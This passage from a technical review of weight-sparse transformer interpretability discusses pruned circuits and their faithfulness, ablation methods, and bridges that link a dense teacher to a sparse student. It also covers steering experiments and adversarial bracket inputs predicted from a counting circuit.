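The channel the attention head writes to keeps its meaning outside the task. Across the pretraining text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues picked it as a good example.

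They are also optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task, just by following the weights. The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Their other two circuits would be harder to find this way. One tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the model reads `current = set()`, a head copies the variable's name into the vector of the `set()` token. Later, when the name comes up again, a head in a deeper layer attends to the `set()` token, which now carries that name, and copies the type from it. The model needs the first copy because the `set()` token on its own doesn't show which variable it belongs to.

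This circuit uses seven attention channels, which have 100 edges to the rest of the model. The remaining circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and Gao and colleagues used it to predict inputs that would fool the model. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the parts they left out of their description have another 1,217. They write that they are "confident" about the string circuit and "reasonably confident" about the counting circuit, but only that they "believe" the model uses the type-tracking one.

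### Circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, LessWrong, 9 February 2026) reports that the pruning algorithm often gave a false picture of the model. Drori did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentored by Nick Turner and Jeff Wu. The sparse models were students in the strict sense, because Drori trained them alongside bridges to a dense model, but none of the results use the bridges, and Drori expects the same results from sparse models trained alone.

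Drori closely followed Gao and colleagues' pruning method, but set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found the opposite.

Drori's most striking test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Drori pruned the same model for the nonsense version and got a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means that it gives the correct word a probability of more than 95%. The ordinary version needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still a very small circuit, and judged by size and task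 loss, it would count as a good explanation of something the model doesn't do.

Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition (a method that splits a network's weights into simpler components), explained how this can happen. An algorithm that can ablate many nodes in a large network can remove some of the important nodes whose effects normally cancel, leaving only the effects that give the desired answer. Suppose that after a male name one node adds 5 to the logit of "is" and another subtracts 5. The two cancel in the full model, so the name has no effect on this logit. If the algorithm removes only the second node, the pruned model predicts "is" after every male name. A network with many thousands of nodes has a vast number of such combinations for the algorithm to exploit.

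Pruning can also mislead on real tasks. One of Drori's circuits for the ordinary pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, so in the pruned model the head attends equally to every token. Its output still comes mostly from the name because the remaining value channels are strongly active on names and hardly at all elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the head also averages over the sentence in the full model.

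Some nodes represent different things in the pruned and full models. Drori found one that is negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. Another acts as a question detector in the pruned model and lowers the logit of the question mark, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question. Anyone labeling nodes from their activity in the pruned model would mislabel both.

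The last test concerned prompts that were not used for pruning. In Drori's other pronoun task, the model reads a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and should continue with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name. The two people had different genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could answer all of them correctly by following either of two rules. The first is to output the pronoun that matches the first name, and the second is to output the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", for example, the second rule gives "her".

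The full model was right 89% of the time when the two names differed in gender and 81% when they matched, so it must mostly follow the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times, varying only the random starting masks and the order of the data. In 77 runs the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, but many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed only the rule about the second name. Both rules fit the pruning data equally well, and more varied prompts would probably have excluded these circuits. But nobody knows in advance which variations matter, and circuits pruned with the same settings behaved quite differently depending on the random seed.

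### A loophole in the normalization

Part of the problem comes from the final normalization before the logits. Pruning reduces the magnitude of the residual stream because most nodes no longer write to it, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and whatever remains comes out larger.

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct word, and the stream's size is 10. After normalization, the signal for the correct word is 1.0 / 10 = 0.1. Now suppose pruning removes eight of the ten nodes and the stream's size falls to 0.5. The signal is then 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, four times as strong as in the full model. The same effect could strengthen the signal in the pronoun circuit described above, where a head attends equally to eight tokens and so passes on only an eighth of the name's value.

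Drori closed the loophole by running the full model on each batch of text, recording the sizes it divided by, and dividing by the same sizes in the pruned model. In the example, the pruned signal would then be 0.2 / 10 = 0.02. With this fix, the circuits for a given loss were much larger, so the original ones had depended on the rescaling.

Fixing the sizes did not make the circuits reliably faithful. On the task with two names, circuits from Drori's model with 3,072 channels did better on same-gender prompts when the sizes were fixed, but those from the model with 1,024 channels did worse. Drori found this surprising and warned that the 100 runs for each model may not be fully independent, because they used the same tuned settings.

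Gao and colleagues fit a scale to the final logits, which gives a circuit a similar freedom because the scale can turn a small logit advantage for the right token into a large one. They do not report how much larger their circuits would be without it.

### Stricter ways to ablate

The nonsense circuit shows that a pruning algorithm can build a false explanation from parts of a sparse model, but the model may still have a simple true one. However, the sixteenfold difference in circuit size was measured with this kind of pruning. Drori therefore suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the algorithm to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

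Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged in an appendix that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Causal scrubbing requires values that the explanation treats as equivalent to be interchangeable. If a neuron supposedly only indicates that a variable holds a string, replacing its activation with one from any other string variable should leave the model's performance unchanged. Nodes that the explanation treats as irrelevant must also be free to take any value they have in ordinary text, but mean ablation tests only their average value.

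Gao and colleagues report that on some tasks, but not on others, their models meet the requirement that values be interchangeable. In early experiments, letting the irrelevant nodes vary was much harder than fixing them at their averages. They still think that mean ablation loses little. They argue that an unusual combination of activations should harm the model much more often than it helps, so mean ablation may overstate a circuit's size but is unlikely to understate it. They also rely on the reverse test, in which ablating the circuit ruins performance.

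Their argument would be convincing if the ablated nodes were random, but the pruning algorithm picks the combination that gives the lowest loss, so it selects for the rare cases in which an unusual state helps. The nonsense circuit is one of these cases. Drori ran that test only with zero ablation. Mean ablation keeps each node closer to its usual values, so Gao and colleagues' circuits may well be less distorted. Drori thinks so too, but adds that even the ordinary pronoun task took about 100 nodes under mean ablation, roughly ten times as many as under zero ablation.

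The reverse test is also inconclusive, because it shows that the full model needs the circuit's nodes but not that it uses them in the way the circuit does. For example, ablating the pronoun head's value channels would hurt the pruned model, where the head attends to everything, and presumably also the full model, where it attends to the name.

Other common methods are weaker still. Activation patching, for example, replaces a node's activation with its activation on the paired prompt with the other answer. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying because patching misses anything the two prompts share. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would ignore the part of the circuit that copies the name. The choice of method has also changed how faithful published circuits in dense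 models appear. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* retested three of these circuits and found that two were much less faithful than reported.

The commenter who explained the cancelling nodes also proposed a remedy. The researcher chooses the nodes to keep, as before, and an opposing algorithm then searches for the combination of other nodes to ablate that makes the circuit's loss as high as possible. In the example of the two cancelling nodes, the algorithm would switch the removed node back on, and the nonsense prediction would disappear. A milder version chooses the ablated nodes at random. The commenter argues that either version also makes it unnecessary to fix the normalization, presumably because a circuit has to work even when the other nodes keep the stream at its normal size.

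The opposing algorithm must be limited, because if it could choose ablations separately for each prompt, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. They developed this method for parameter decomposition. To compare sparse and dense models as Drori calls for, someone would need to apply it, or something like it, to both.

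### Single weights

Removing one weight at a time avoids much of this trouble, because there is no large set of ablations that could combine to produce a new behaviour. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, described above, uses this method. Its ICML 2026 abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports that 17–35% of the nonzero weights in sparse models had a short description that worked on new text, compared with 5–9% in dense models. The lower figures given earlier count only weights whose descriptions held up across ten new passages.

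The stricter count is better because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim choose the best of about 100 candidate descriptions for each weight, so some will look good by luck, as a pruned circuit can. Testing the descriptions on new text exposes the lucky ones. When the researchers drew fresh passages, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with only 47% in the dense Pythia-70m. The absolute percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which of four language models writes the descriptions, but the sparse models did better with all four.

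A description that passes identifies where a weight matters without explaining what it computes there. Even so, weights can reveal more than neurons do. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers, so its activity alone would suggest a digit detector. But the descriptions of its nine nonzero incoming weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a weight in the string-closing circuit, which keeps the model from predicting a closing quotation mark while it is still inside the string. They scored each description of the weight on a scale where 1 is the best normal result and 0.75 is a pass. The best description that could refer only to the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The best one that could also refer to the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

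## Bridges between a dense teacher and a weight-sparse student

The circuits described so far come from weight-sparse models, and finding one is not evidence that a dense model works the same way. To study a particular trained dense model, Gao and colleagues freeze its weights and use it as a teacher for a weight-sparse student. They train the student together with bridges that translate between the two networks' activations, so training also adjusts the student to make the translations work.

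### One bridge before every sublayer

The student has as many layers as the teacher (four each in Gao and colleagues' experiments), so every attention block and MLP in one network has a counterpart in the other. One bridge sits before each of these sublayers. Number the sublayers from 0 and let L be the number of them, which is eight in a four-layer model. Write hᵢᵈ for the dense teacher's residual stream just before sublayer i, and hᵢˢ for the sparse student's. Each bridge has an encoder fᵢ and a decoder gᵢ:

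fᵢ(hᵢᵈ) = AbsTopK(Fᵢ hᵢᵈ), which should come close to hᵢˢ

gᵢ(hᵢˢ) = Σⱼ (value of student channel j) × (row j of Gᵢ), which should come close to hᵢᵈ

Fᵢ and Gᵢ are matrices of learned weights. Fᵢ has one row per student channel and one column per teacher channel. The dot product of a row with the teacher's activations gives a first estimate of that student channel. AbsTopK, which the student also applies at its own nodes, then zeroes all but the estimates largest in magnitude. The decoder, Gᵢ, has no such step. Row j of Gᵢ lists how much one unit of student channel j adds to each teacher channel, so each row is a direction in the teacher's residual stream.

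### Why a bridge is a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a latent, represents one concept, even where the original channels each mix several. A sparse autoencoder usually consists of a linear encoder, a function that sets most values to zero, and a linear decoder. A bridge has the same parts, so Gao and colleagues note that it can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the channels of the student's residual stream.

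An ordinary sparse autoencoder trains on the difference between a vector and its own reconstruction. None of the bridge losses measures that difference, but they keep it small indirectly. Because the decoder is linear, the reconstruction error splits into two pieces:

g(f(hᵈ)) − hᵈ = g(f(hᵈ) − hˢ) + (g(hˢ) − hᵈ)

The first part of the round-trip error is the encoder's error after decoding, and the second is the decoder's own error. If both maps predict well, encoding the teacher's vector into the student's channels and decoding it back approximately recovers the original.

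The student's latents are also the activations of a working network, so sparse weights that a person can read connect the latents at one boundary to those at the next. The same channels also continue from layer to layer, because each sublayer adds to the residual stream. By contrast, autoencoders trained separately at two layers have unrelated latents, and researchers still have to work out the computation between them. AbsTopK also lets a latent be negative, as the quote-type channel is inside a single-quoted string, while many autoencoders allow only positive values.

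The student's width limits how many concepts a bridge can separate. Gao and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders typically have millions of latents, while their sparse models have thousands of channels. They suspect that wider models would remove some of the mixing of concepts that remains in their circuits.

The encoder's squared error also cannot reach zero, because the encoder outputs mostly exact zeros and the student's residual stream is rarely exactly zero. This mismatch is small and probably has a limited effect, since each student sublayer keeps only its largest reads and would discard most of the small values. But those values stay in the stream, where they could add up to something that a later sublayer reads.

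### The training losses

Four terms make up the loss. One is the student's ordinary pretraining loss. The others involve the bridges.

The normalized squared error compares the translated activations with the real ones, in both directions:

Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ) ]

NMSE is the squared distance between prediction and target, divided by a measure of the target's size so that boundaries with large activations don't dominate the sum. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family of losses and divides by the target's squared length, giving ‖prediction − target‖² / ‖target‖².

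The remaining terms come from hybrid runs, in which text enters one network and the prediction comes out of the other. Let Rᵢᵈ(h) be the probabilities the teacher outputs if its residual stream before sublayer i is set to h and it computes the rest normally, and let Rᵢˢ(h) be the same for the student. Let yᵈ be the teacher's normal output. The losses are

teacher to student: Σᵢ KL( yᵈ, Rᵢˢ(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ)) )

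student to teacher: Σᵢ KL( yᵈ, Rᵢᵈ(gᵢ(hᵢˢ)) )

where KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), summed over all possible next tokens k. In a teacher-to-student run, the teacher processes the text up to boundary i, the encoder translates its activations, and the student finishes the job. In a student-to-teacher run, the student starts and the teacher finishes. In both cases the target is the teacher's normal output. This is distillation at temperature 1, except that the student does only part of the work in each run.

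The two kinds of run train different parts of the student. A teacher-to-student run that switches at boundary 5 of 8 trains sublayers 5, 6 and 7 of the student to continue correctly from the teacher's state. A student-to-teacher run that switches there trains sublayers 0 to 4 to produce a state from which the teacher can continue. The teacher's weights don't change, but the gradient passes back through them to reach the decoder and the student. Both kinds of run train the sublayers in the middle of the student, so these have to work with states from the earlier part of the teacher and produce states that the later part can use.

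The pretraining loss and the KL terms have slightly different targets. If a token comes next 70% of the time in some context but the teacher gives it a probability of 60%, the pretraining loss pushes the student towards 70% and the KL terms push it towards 60%. Unless the teacher predicts as well as possible, the student has to compromise between predicting text well and matching the teacher. The pretraining loss is still useful because it is the only term that trains the student end to end, from its own token embeddings to its own output. The KL term that comes closest to this uses the teacher's embeddings and switches to the student immediately after them.

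### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The teacher's residual stream has two channels and the student's has four, and the encoder keeps the two largest of its four estimates. Both networks are about to run their last sublayer, and the text is inside a double-quoted string. The teacher's activations are (3, 1). We leave out the normalization before each sublayer for now.

| Student channel | Encoder row | Estimate | After AbsTopK | Student's own value | Decoder row |
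|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1, −1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | −0.1, 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | −1, 0 |

The first estimate is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the others are computed the same way. The encoder outputs (2, 1, 0, 0), while the student, run by itself on the same text, has (2, 0.9, 0, 0.1). The squared distance between these vectors is 0.02 and the squared length of the student's vector is 4.82, so the encoder's normalized error is about 0.004.

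In the hybrid run, the student continues from (2, 1, 0, 0) instead of its own activations. Suppose channel 2 holds the quote type (positive for double, negative for single), channel 3 is the logit of a closing double quote, and the student's last MLP adds twice channel 2 to channel 3. The stream becomes (2, 1, 2, 0). If the only alternative is a closing single quote with a logit of 0, the probability of the double quote is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or 0.88. If the teacher's probability is 0.90, the run adds a KL divergence of 0.002 to the loss.

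In the opposite direction, the decoder turns the student's activations into 2 × (1, 1) + 0.9 × (1, −1) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (2.8, 1.1), compared with the teacher's (3, 1). The normalized error is 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. Suppose the rest of the teacher subtracts its second channel from its first and multiplies by 1.1 to get the logit of the double quote. The teacher's own activations give a logit of 2.2 and a probability of 0.90. The decoded activations give a logit of 1.87 and a probability of 0.87. The KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.005.

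A different decoder might have produced (3.2, 1.2), which has a larger squared error, 0.008. The difference between the channels is still 2, however, so the teacher's prediction would not change. Squared error weights all directions equally, but the network may respond strongly to some and ignore others. The KL terms measure an error by its effect on the prediction.

Hu and colleagues found that low squared error alone was poor evidence that a copy's layers were interchangeable with the original's. They studied a mathematics model with 7 billion weights and a reasoning model made by training it further on long chains of reasoning. They built a copy of the reasoning model that kept its attention blocks but used the mathematics model's MLPs, and added 8,192 units to each MLP, few of them active at once, to supply the difference. The copy and the reasoning model have the same width, so activations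 can pass between them without an encoder or decoder. When the researchers trained the units without the hybrid-run losses, the squared error stayed low, but the KL divergence rose substantially once they replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with the copy's.

### Why each run switches only once

A forward pass can use the teacher for some sublayers and the student for others, which gives 2ᴸ possible patterns for a model with L sublayers. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, because a student sublayer that does the same job as its teacher counterpart should work in every pattern. Their four-layer models have eight sublayers and so 256 patterns, while a 50-layer model would have about 10³⁰.

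They train only on runs that switch between the models once, and describe this as a first-order approximation of the full set. A four-layer model has 16 such runs, eight in each direction. The teacher-to-student runs pass through 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 student sublayers, in addition to the eight in the student's normal run. If every run takes place at every training step, the student computes 44 sublayers instead of 8, or 5.5 times as many. For a model with L sublayers, the factor is (L + 3)/2, which is about 30 for a 28-layer model with 56 sublayers. This multiplies the compute needed for weight-sparse training, which is already high. Choosing a few boundaries at random for each batch would reduce the compute but make the gradients noisier.

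Replacing one sublayer in the middle of the teacher with the student's version is the most direct test of whether that sublayer matches. This requires switching into the student and back, which none of the training runs does. Each switch also uses a bridge, and the bridges' errors could add up.

Hu and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point. They also trained only on runs with one switch, although their 28-layer models allow about 270 million patterns of replaced layers. After training, they replaced the first k layers of the reasoning model, the last k, or only layer k. The KL divergence was always lower than when they replaced all the layers, even for the single-layer replacements that training had never covered. But their two networks share the same attention blocks and the same kind of residual stream. A weight-sparse student shares only the number of layers with its teacher,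 so its errors may well accumulate faster.

### Carrying a change from the student into the teacher

Bridges also let a researcher turn a finding about the student into an experiment on the teacher. Gao and colleagues first prune the student to a small circuit for one task. From the circuit they pick by hand a channel that matters when they ablate it and that seems to encode some concept, such as the quote type. They run the student on two versions of a prompt, for example one with a double and one with a single opening quote, and record the channel's activation at every token in both. They then add a change to the teacher's activations as it reads the first version:

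Δₜ = s · r · (c′ₜ − cₜ) · Gⱼ

cₜ is the activation of student channel j at token t for the prompt as given, and c′ₜ is its activation in the other version. Gⱼ is the decoder row for that channel, at the bridge before the sublayer in question. The steering strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the whole difference. The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each teacher channel. Before the opening quote the two prompts are identical, and a transformer of this kind only looks backward, so the rows for those tokens contain only zeros.

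The scale ratio r is needed because the bridge and the intervention operate at slightly different places. The bridge translates the residual streams before normalization, and one of its jobs is to compensate for any difference in their overall size. The intervention changes the values that a sublayer reads after normalization, when both networks' activations have a typical size of 1. The decoder's correction for size would then be wrong. If a student value before normalization is the normalized value times RMSˢ, and a teacher value after normalization is the original divided by RMSᵈ, the right correction is

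r = RMSˢ / RMSᵈ

where each RMS is the root-mean-square size of that network's residual stream. Gao and colleagues average these sizes over a reference data set, so r is a constant for each boundary.

Continuing with the invented numbers, let the average sizes be 1.1 for the student and 2.2 for the teacher, so r is 0.5. At the final token, the normalized value of channel 2 is 0.8 for the double-quoted prompt and −0.8 for the single-quoted one, a difference of −1.6. The decoder row for channel 2 is (1, −1), so the change at full strength is 0.5 × (−1.6) × (1, −1) = (−0.8, 0.8). This moves the teacher's normalized activations from (1.36, 0.45) to (0.56, 1.25), so the second channel is now the larger. The probability of a double quote falls from 0.90 to 0.16, or to 0.57 at half strength.

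Only the change passes through the decoder, and the encoder isn't used. The teacher keeps its own activations, with the decoded change added to them, so errors in how the bridge translates the rest of the student's state don't affect the experiment. This works because the decoder is linear. With a nonlinear decoder, the translation of a change in one channel would depend on the values of all the other channels.

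It is less certain that one decoder row is the right translation of one channel. Suppose two student channels always rise and fall together in ordinary text, and one unit of both corresponds to (2, 0) in the teacher. Rows of (1, 0) and (1, 0) fit this perfectly, as do (2, 0) and (0, 0), or (1, 5) and (1, −5). The losses are the same for all three pairs because no text moves one channel without the other, but an intervention on a single channel gives a different result for each. If such an intervention fails, the explanation of the student may still be correct. Success, which Gao and colleagues found to differing degrees in their two tests, is better evidence than low bridge losses because the training never included changes of this kind.

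### What perfect losses would guarantee

Suppose that every bridge loss were zero on the whole training distribution, setting aside the small values that AbsTopK removes. The encoder would then turn the teacher's state before sublayer i into exactly the student's state. The student's sublayer would turn this into the student's next state, and the next decoder would turn that into exactly the teacher's next state. Writing Mᵢᵈ and Mᵢˢ for the two sublayers, including the step that adds each sublayer's result to the stream, this gives

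Mᵢᵈ(h) = gᵢ₊₁( Mᵢˢ( fᵢ(h) ) )

for every state h that the teacher reaches on that text. The two networks would compute the same function sublayer by sublayer, up to translation. For the last sublayer there is no later bridge, so the final prediction has to serve as the check.

If the losses were zero, all the mixed patterns would also work, including those the training leaves out, because each switch would pass on exactly the state that the next network would have had anyway. Training on single switches alone therefore matters only to the extent that the losses are above zero, which in practice they always will be.

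Matching every sublayer is a much stronger constraint than matching the final output, because it restricts where and when each piece of information moves. In the type-tracking circuit, for example, the student copies the variable's name into the vector of the `set()` token. If the teacher solved the task without ever putting the name there, the encoder would have nothing from which to predict the student's copy, because it works on one token's vector at a time. The loss would stay high, and training would push the student towards a different method, which ordinary distillation would not do.

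However, the squared error requires the decoder to reproduce everything in the teacher's residual stream, including information that the teacher never uses again. A student with few nonzero weights may use some of them to carry this information, at the expense of circuits that matter for the prediction. The student-to-teacher KL term is less strict because it only requires that the decoded state lead to the same output.

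### What perfect losses would leave open

Bridges match the teacher and student at the boundaries of each sublayer, but the two models can still compute differently inside it. A thousand of the teacher's neurons could jointly compute what one neuron computes in the student, and the bridges on either side would fit equally well. Attention heads can differ in the same way. The head in the pruned pronoun circuit attended evenly to every token, yet it passed on the name's gender just as a head that attends sharply to the name would. If the teacher used one of these heads and the student the other, the difference would not show up in any bridge loss.

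Networks that behave alike can differ internally when nothing ties the parts of one to the parts of the other. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made GPT-2's attention sparse while preserving its performance. The sparse model's attention patterns matched the dense model's only to a limited degree, though reliably more than chance. The training was not meant to preserve the dense model's circuits and used no bridges, so the study does not estimate how much bridges would help.

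The losses also do little to make the student match the teacher on rare inputs, because they are averages over the training text. If a behaviour appears on one token in a million, even a badly wrong prediction there, with a KL divergence of 5, raises the average by only 0.000005. This is a problem for anyone trying to find out whether a model behaves unusually only under special conditions. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged student on a narrow kind of text, which would give such a behaviour far more weight in the loss, but researchers would have to know beforehand what kind of text to collect.

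The bridges may also do some of the computation themselves. Separating concepts that are in superposition takes a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU in the toy model described earlier, and AbsTopK gives the encoder one. In a teacher-to-student run, the encoder could therefore cleanly recover a concept that the teacher's own neurons can use only in a noisy form, and the student would continue from a better state than the teacher ever has. The decoder can do less of this because it can only add up fixed directions.

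Gao and colleagues criticize methods that rely on sparse activations alone, because the resulting circuits "may reflect the chosen abstractions in addition to the model's true mechanisms". Some of this criticism also applies to bridged students. Researchers choose the student's width, its number of nonzero weights and the form of its attention heads, and these choices limit how the student can express the teacher's computation. The advantage of the weight-sparse student is that researchers can inspect its whole computation between two bridges, so no part of that computation is left unexplained.

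### A public bridged model

Gao and colleagues have released the sparse models and pruned circuits from their experiments. asher577, a Hugging Face user outside OpenAI, has since trained and shared a bridged student, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*. According to its model card, the student is a two-layer weight-sparse transformer with a residual stream of 1,024 channels, trained by Gao and colleagues' procedure on three billion tokens of simple English stories. One weight in 64 is nonzero, and the encoders keep a quarter of their estimates.

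The teacher is a small dense story model with a 5.79-megabyte weight file, according to jacobcd52's listing for *ss_d128_f1 / pytorch_model.bin*. If each weight takes four bytes, the model has about 1.4 million weights. This fits a two-layer transformer with 128 channels, the width the model's name suggests. We can then estimate the sizes of the three parts if we assume that the student has the usual proportions and that its bridges are dense matrices.

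| Part | Possible weights | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 128 channels | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| Student, 1,024 channels | 34 million | 0.5 million |
| Four bridges | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |

On these assumptions, the bridges contain about twice as many nonzero weights as the student. Reading a circuit in the student doesn't require reading the bridges, but any claim about the teacher depends on them. One could train the same kind of bridges to an unrelated sparse model and see how low the losses get, to estimate how much of the agreement between the two networks comes from the student and how much from the dense bridges.

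The card of asher577 reports no losses and no tests of the bridges. Two layers give four sublayers and only 16 mixed patterns, eight of which the training covers. Testing all 16 would take little compute and would show directly whether training on single switches is enough for a weight-sparse student.

As of October 2026, Gao and colleagues' own steering tests appear to be the only published evaluation of a bridge between a dense and a weight-sparse transformer. The replication on simple stories did not test its bridges. Hu and colleagues' study is the closest thing to an independent test. They traced the habit of writing hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 of their added units, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these units from the copy shortened its responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same units' contribution in the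 reasoning model itself also shortened the responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. A finding about the copy therefore carried over to the original, which is encouraging for the hybrid-run losses but leaves the encoders and decoders untested, since Hu and colleagues needed neither.

The lack of follow-up partly reflects priorities. When Gao and colleagues announced the work, they wrote that their main hope was to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, which would need no teacher or bridges. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, they still call their results on existing dense models preliminary.

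## Evidence that sparse and dense transformers work alike

The most direct evidence comes from two steering tests in which Gao and colleagues used bridges to carry a change from a weight-sparse student into a dense teacher, a four-layer model of Python code. The remaining evidence comes from pairs of models that were not trained to match. It bears on the broader hope that sparse and dense transformers develop similar mechanisms on their own, so that people can learn about dense models by studying a sparse one, even without a bridge.

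### Steering a dense teacher through its student

For the first test, Gao and colleagues pruned a four-layer student to its circuit for closing strings, which resembled the one they had found in a larger sparse model. At the input to the student's last attention block, they hand-picked a channel in this circuit that encoded the quote type. Then they gave the teacher a double-quoted string and used the bridge to steer it towards the channel's value for a single-quoted string. As they steered more strongly, the teacher's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

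The second test concerned whether the next token should be a colon, as after `while True`, or a new line, as after `return True`. Gao and colleagues coupled a second student to the same teacher and chose a channel at the input to the student's last MLP. This channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. They gave the teacher code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The teacher's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the quote test. In their caption, they describe both results as consistent with "at least partially successful editing".

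The quote test gives evidence about how the teacher works as well as what it outputs. The change enters the teacher only through what its last attention block reads. If the change is concentrated at the opening quote, as the student's circuit suggests, it can reach the end of the string only if that block carries it there. This would mean that the teacher, like the student, stores the quote type at the opening quote and fetches it in its last layer, which is how Gao and colleagues interpret the result. However, they applied the change at every token where the student's channel differed, so it would be worth repeating the test with the change at the opening quote alone.

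The colon result may be weaker because the change affects only what the last MLP reads, so anything that earlier layers have already written to the stream in favour of a new line still reaches the output. The decoder row may also be an imperfect translation of the student's channel, since training never moves one channel by itself. It is hard to tell how weak the result is, because Gao and colleagues don't state the final probabilities and their plot has a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 1. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 would cover half the height of the plot, yet the teacher would still give the colon only a 1% chance.

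A stronger version of these tests would need several controls, such as pushing the teacher by the same amount in other directions. A large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a confident prediction, and if the teacher gives the single quote a probability of 1%, a disturbance that evens the odds raises it fiftyfold. Random directions would be a weak control. In a stream with 1,000 channels, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any particular direction, so it would barely affect how the teacher represents the quote type. The decoder rows of other student channels would be a harder control, because they point in directions that the teacher uses. The published plots include a reference marked "random", but Gao and colleagues don't explain whether it refers to random changes or to the result of guessing.

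The tests also cover only two hand-picked channels, on two of the 20 tasks, with a different student for each. Choosing channels by a fixed rule, such as taking the most important channel of every circuit in one student, would show how often the method works. The change should also leave unrelated predictions alone. If it switches the teacher's quotation marks but also makes it worse at tracking which variables are in scope, it has damaged the teacher more generally. Mechanistic correspondence also requires that changes with no effect on the student have none on the teacher, and neither test checks this.

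The most informative control would steer the teacher without using the student. A researcher can take the difference between the teacher's average activations on many single-quoted and many double-quoted strings, or train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to find the direction that separates the two groups. The decoder learns to predict the teacher's activations from the student's, so its row for the quote-type channel is probably close to the difference in averages. If steering with a direction found this way works equally well, the experiment shows that the teacher has a direction for quote type, which researchers can find without a sparse student.

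In the student's circuit, the attention head finds the opening quote through a detector channel that is separate from the stored quote type. A probe for quote type would not reveal this mechanism. If the teacher works the same way, erasing the translated detector channel should stop its last attention block from finding the quote but leave the stored type intact. Gao and colleagues did not report such a test.

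### An attack predicted from a sparse circuit

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand. One of them determines whether the model closes a list of numbers with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. This circuit comes from a sparse model trained without a teacher, and it works by a crude form of counting.

Each opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. In layer 2, an attention head adds these channels up into a single value that is active at every opening bracket. The head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all tokens so far and averages this value over them. It writes the average to a channel that represents how deeply the list is nested.

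A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the nesting channel as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax denominator that lets the head attend to nothing. Suppose the match between query and key is 100 times the average and the sink's score is 7.5. If the average is 0.05, a matching token gets exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(7.5)), or about 8% of the attention. If the average is 0.10, the token gets about 92%. The head therefore writes strongly to the output only for nested lists, where it favours `]]`.

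An average makes a poor counter, because it depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. With the same invented numbers, the circuit makes two kinds of mistake:

| Text before the closing bracket | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |
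| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`. To test the other mistake, which they call context dilution, they lengthened nested lists to as many as 70 elements. On the longer lists, the unpruned model failed to predict `]]`. The probability of `]]` fell along with the nesting channel's activation.

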